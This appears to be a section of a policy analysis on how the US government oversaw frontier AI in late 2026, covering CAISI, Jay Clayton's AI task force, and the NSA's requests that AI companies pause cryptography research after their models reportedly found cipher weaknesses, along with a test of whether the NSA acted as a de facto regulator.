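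CAISI, then under its earlier name, ran and published those 2024 tests with the British institute. In June 2026, a Wall Street Journal report suggested that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to allow publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). Any such instruction must have allowed exceptions, because CAISI and the British institute published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

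The British institute is a better example of how to explain a test than of how to act on the results, because it cannot delay a model's release. It also depends on companies for access, so a company that expected an embarrassing report could refuse to cooperate. Its reports leave out details that would help attackers.

It does show that a government can publish results on hacking without revealing the test questions. British officials also did this without excluding GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, whose head sat on the advisory board of the task force that became the institute. Budd wanted a similar arrangement in Washington. He called the NSA's expertise "critical" and asked that the agency work with CAISI while CAISI kept publishing.

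## The intelligence director's task force and the NSA's requests to AI companies, October to December 2026

On 4 October 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a federal task force on AI. Two months later, reporters revealed that the NSA had asked American AI companies to stop some of their research on encryption.

### The Super Intelligence Force

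Trump called the task force the "Super Intelligence Force" because he wanted people to call AI "super intelligence". ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) reports that he had hosted AI executives at the White House the week before and said they had signed a voluntary accord that would in effect let the industry police itself. The task force was to coordinate federal work on AI and consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others. It would report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

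The task force had 120 days to deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report was due on 1 February 2027.

Accounts differ on the role of Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the civilian agency for consumer protection and competition. Ruberry reports that Ferguson and Clayton would both head the task force, while ABC News lists Ferguson only as a member. Two weeks later Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, described Clayton as the chair and reported that the task force was focusing on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

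If so, Ferguson's role could matter a lot, because the FTC already has the power to act against companies that deceive their customers. It has to set out its case in a complaint, which the company can contest before a judge. An AI company could defend itself much better there than against a private request from the NSA.

### Whether intelligence officials are in charge

VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI "almost certainly played a role" in Trump's choice of Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, but he cites no source for this. Gold gives a simpler explanation, quoting praise of Clayton as "hyper-competent" and a good problem-solver. Clayton's career fits that explanation. He is a lawyer who had never been an intelligence officer. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and later became the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan.

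The membership also suggests that Trump was relying on Clayton himself more than on the office of intelligence director. Besides Clayton and Ferguson, the two reports from 4 October list the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, former AI adviser David Sacks, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Clayton is the only intelligence official among the eight. The task force's main announced product is a report, and nobody has said that the group can approve or block a model. Clayton does not command the NSA, whose director answers to the defence secretary.

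Clayton's position as intelligence director still gives the intelligence agencies an advantage. He can draw on their analysts, so the task force may learn about AI mainly from them. The task force's report must also address the government's responsibilities, which presumably include the NSA's role. The head of the intelligence community would then help decide how much power one of its agencies should have. If Clayton leaves his post, Trump will have to choose whether the next director takes over the task force, which will make it clearer whether Trump wanted Clayton himself or the intelligence community to lead it.

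### The cryptography affair by date

According to VandeHei, the administration and the AI companies had been talking privately since the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the NSA and CAISI that they could plausibly break encryption if they used enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, and the matter stayed secret for months.

The first report of a pause came on 30 November, when the news site The Information wrote that OpenAI had stopped work on potential breakthroughs in cryptography. On the same day, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum ciphers, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Many people confused this research with the secret, unpublished findings. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the Financial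 Times reported that those findings had prompted the government's next step.

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some ciphers in use. They added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to post-quantum ciphers at once. An order Trump signed in June had given agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Eight technology companies endorsed the new guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). A cryptographer quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* called such a warning from the NSA "quite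 rare".

The agencies did not name the affected ciphers, so people guessed. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had received a briefing but could not yet share all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of encryption on the web. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), an essay by an independent security expert, collects other clues. Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a common elliptic curve, was "broken". Cryptographers often use that word for attacks that are still too slow to be practical. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, suspected an attack on similar curves, based on the methods the NSA had told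 operators to remove.

Valsorda's reasoning resembles Flerov's in 1942, since the NSA could hardly give useful advice without hinting at what worried it. The guess may be wrong, because the guidance did not say that anyone had weakened those methods, and the government does not currently approve them for its most sensitive systems.

NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards, named no ciphers in its short statement of 3 December. The value of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian worried that frightened organisations would break important systems by rushing to replace their encryption. Officials who withhold details to avoid panic can therefore cause some of it if the warning they issue is alarming.

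Also on 3 December, The New York Times reported the NSA's request to OpenAI and Anthropic. In a joint statement two days later, the companies said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also planned to move their systems to post-quantum ciphers by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned. The White House circulated the statement along with one from Clayton, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential.

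### Whether any company paused

| Account | Who made the request | Who paused |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, 3 December, as Geo News describes it | The NSA | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Joint statement, 5 December | Mentions no request | Announces no pause |
| Reuters, 6 December, carried by Geo News | The NSA | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| VandeHei, 6 December | The Trump administration | Unclear whether all of them did |

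The Reuters account is the most detailed, though it relies on two unnamed sources. One said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and both said Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters' questions, and OpenAI referred the reporters to the joint statement.

That statement is consistent with a pause. The companies wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and they could keep doing that after telling researchers to stop looking for new attacks. Anthropic's lattice paper came out during its reported pause, but the researchers may have finished the work earlier. A pause could also have been partial. According to Faisal's description of the Times account, the NSA wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. All three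 companies most likely cut back, but outsiders do not know by how much.

One of the Reuters sources complained that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The pause probably used up less of the American lead than the two-thirds this comparison implies, because it covered only one subject and other estimates from 2026 put the lead at six to eight months.

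According to Geo News, the NSA was considering security clearances for future work and had also proposed that it get a "first look" at significant findings in AI code-breaking and that there be limits on what paying customers could do with the models.

The "first look" is the more troubling proposal, because the NSA breaks foreign ciphers as well as protecting American ones. Suppose an AI company finds a weakness in a cipher that both American banks and a foreign army use. The NSA might want to read the army's messages for a year before anyone warned the banks. Under the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several agencies weigh a flaw's usefulness for spying against the need to repair it. But they can weigh only the flaws that reach them, and they usually deliberate in secret. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, a question that only people with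 access to classified information can answer.

### The models that the government reportedly rejected

VandeHei writes that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", but he names no model, gives no dates, and cites no document, official or company for the claim. He says it is not entirely clear why officials keep this regulation secret. He says he learned about the encryption affair during a week of travel between Washington and San Francisco.

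VandeHei's "several" may include cases the public already knew about. In June the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and White House officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. "Pulled back" could fairly describe all three models. But VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise, which suggests he had other cases in mind.

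The legal authority for any further rejections is unknown too. Executive Order 14409 gives nobody the power to block a model's release. Officials could have used export controls again, or asked companies not to release their models. A company could challenge an export control letter in court, as Anthropic's customer tried to do in June, but a company that agreed to a request would have no formal decision to appeal, even if it had felt unable to refuse.

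"Rejected" could also mean something milder, such as that reviewers advised a company to fix a fault and it released the model a month later. No public evidence connects the government to the delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the autumn. If the government asked for either delay, the company involved gave its customers an incomplete explanation.

### Prudent cooperation or a secret regulator

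VandeHei calls the government's actions "smart, proactive thinking", and on encryption he has a good case. The companies reported a danger they could have kept to themselves, and the government warned the public before anyone is known to have exploited it. Replacement ciphers already existed, so people who heard the warning could act on it. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than the companies had expected and that all three welcomed the guidance.

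OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also defended the government's role, saying on a podcast that how such research proceeds, and "who sees what when", was a decision for the government. His support carries some weight because the restrictions limit his own company, though he has good reason to stay friendly with officials who can restrict its next model.

The months of silence had a downside, however. The NSA itself warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. A hospital that sent patient records in September under a weakened cipher cannot take them back, and an earlier warning might have led it to switch ciphers. It could have switched anyway, since the government had recommended post-quantum ciphers for years, but it did not know how urgent this had become.

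VandeHei compares the NSA's scrutiny of models to "a secret regulatory regime", and critics object to it for that reason. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know about the encryption findings are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke publicly. If so, the government would have the same leverage over them as it has over people with security clearances. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and to have NIST speak for it instead of the NSA. This would help outsiders judge whether the response was proportionate, but it would also increase the risk that somebody revealed enough to help an attacker.

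The encryption warning led to public advice that experts could examine, and the companies confirmed the findings behind it. The reported rejections of models have produced nothing that outsiders could check, so officials' good judgment on the encryption warning is not evidence that they were right to reject any models.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, treats disclosure and the pace of research as separate questions, though the NSA's request combined them. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes coordination between AI companies, security agencies and researchers. She thinks discoverers should be careful about how they disclose a weakness, especially when people need time to repair it, but she opposes slowing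 the research itself.

Goldwasser argues that people should trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, not because nobody has published an attack. She also doubts that governments can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. An American pause would therefore leave foreign researchers free to find the same weaknesses. Soghoian made the same point to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she may benefit from interest in the subject, but her argument does not depend on the company's success.

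The main reason to disagree with her is that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. The dispute depends on timing. Suppose, for example, that replacing a cipher takes 18 months and a rival would need 12 months to find the weakness on its own.

- If an American company finds the weakness today and warns people, they finish the replacement in month 18. The rival can attack from month 12, so they are exposed for six months.
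- If the rival steals the finding in month two, they are exposed for 16 months.
- If the company pauses, and people learn of the weakness only when the rival starts using it in month 12, they are exposed for 18 months.

In this example, research is better than a pause even if the rival steals the result. But if the rival would have needed ten years to find the weakness alone, most people would probably have replaced the cipher by then. A pause might then cause no exposure, while research followed by theft would still cause 16 months of it. The case for a pause therefore depends on American companies being far ahead of everyone else.

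Goldwasser's position seems stronger than the NSA's, provided the companies can protect what they find. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, so others probably can too. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major companies and independent experts also think controls on the research would hurt national security. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and eventually failed.

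### The four-part test

The table applies the test for a de facto governor to the NSA, treating encryption research and unreleased models separately because the evidence differs.

| Condition | Encryption research | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| Sets or applies the standard | Probably: it reportedly asked for the pause and proposed the rules for future work | Yes for the "covered frontier model" threshold; unknown for the reported rejections |
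| Has access that others lack | Yes: the companies confirm that they reported secret findings to the government | Probably: VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models |
| Can delay or stop the work | Probably: three companies reportedly paused at its request | Unclear: VandeHei links it to delays but does not say who rejected models |
| Faces no outside review | Probably: no such review is known | Probably: no such review is known |

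The NSA therefore came much closer to governing AI research on encryption than it had to governing AI models by September. It apparently needed no new law or order, since the companies complied with a request. The evidence for the pause comes mostly from anonymous sources, and this conclusion would be weaker if the companies had continued.

The lack of any publicly known review is also weak evidence that none took place, because the congressional intelligence committees may have received secret briefings. A briefing alone, however, would not let them overturn the NSA's request. Clayton's task force includes officials from outside the NSA's chain of command, such as Ferguson, so Trump could ask it to review the agency's decisions. Nobody has announced that the task force may see the evidence behind those decisions or change them.
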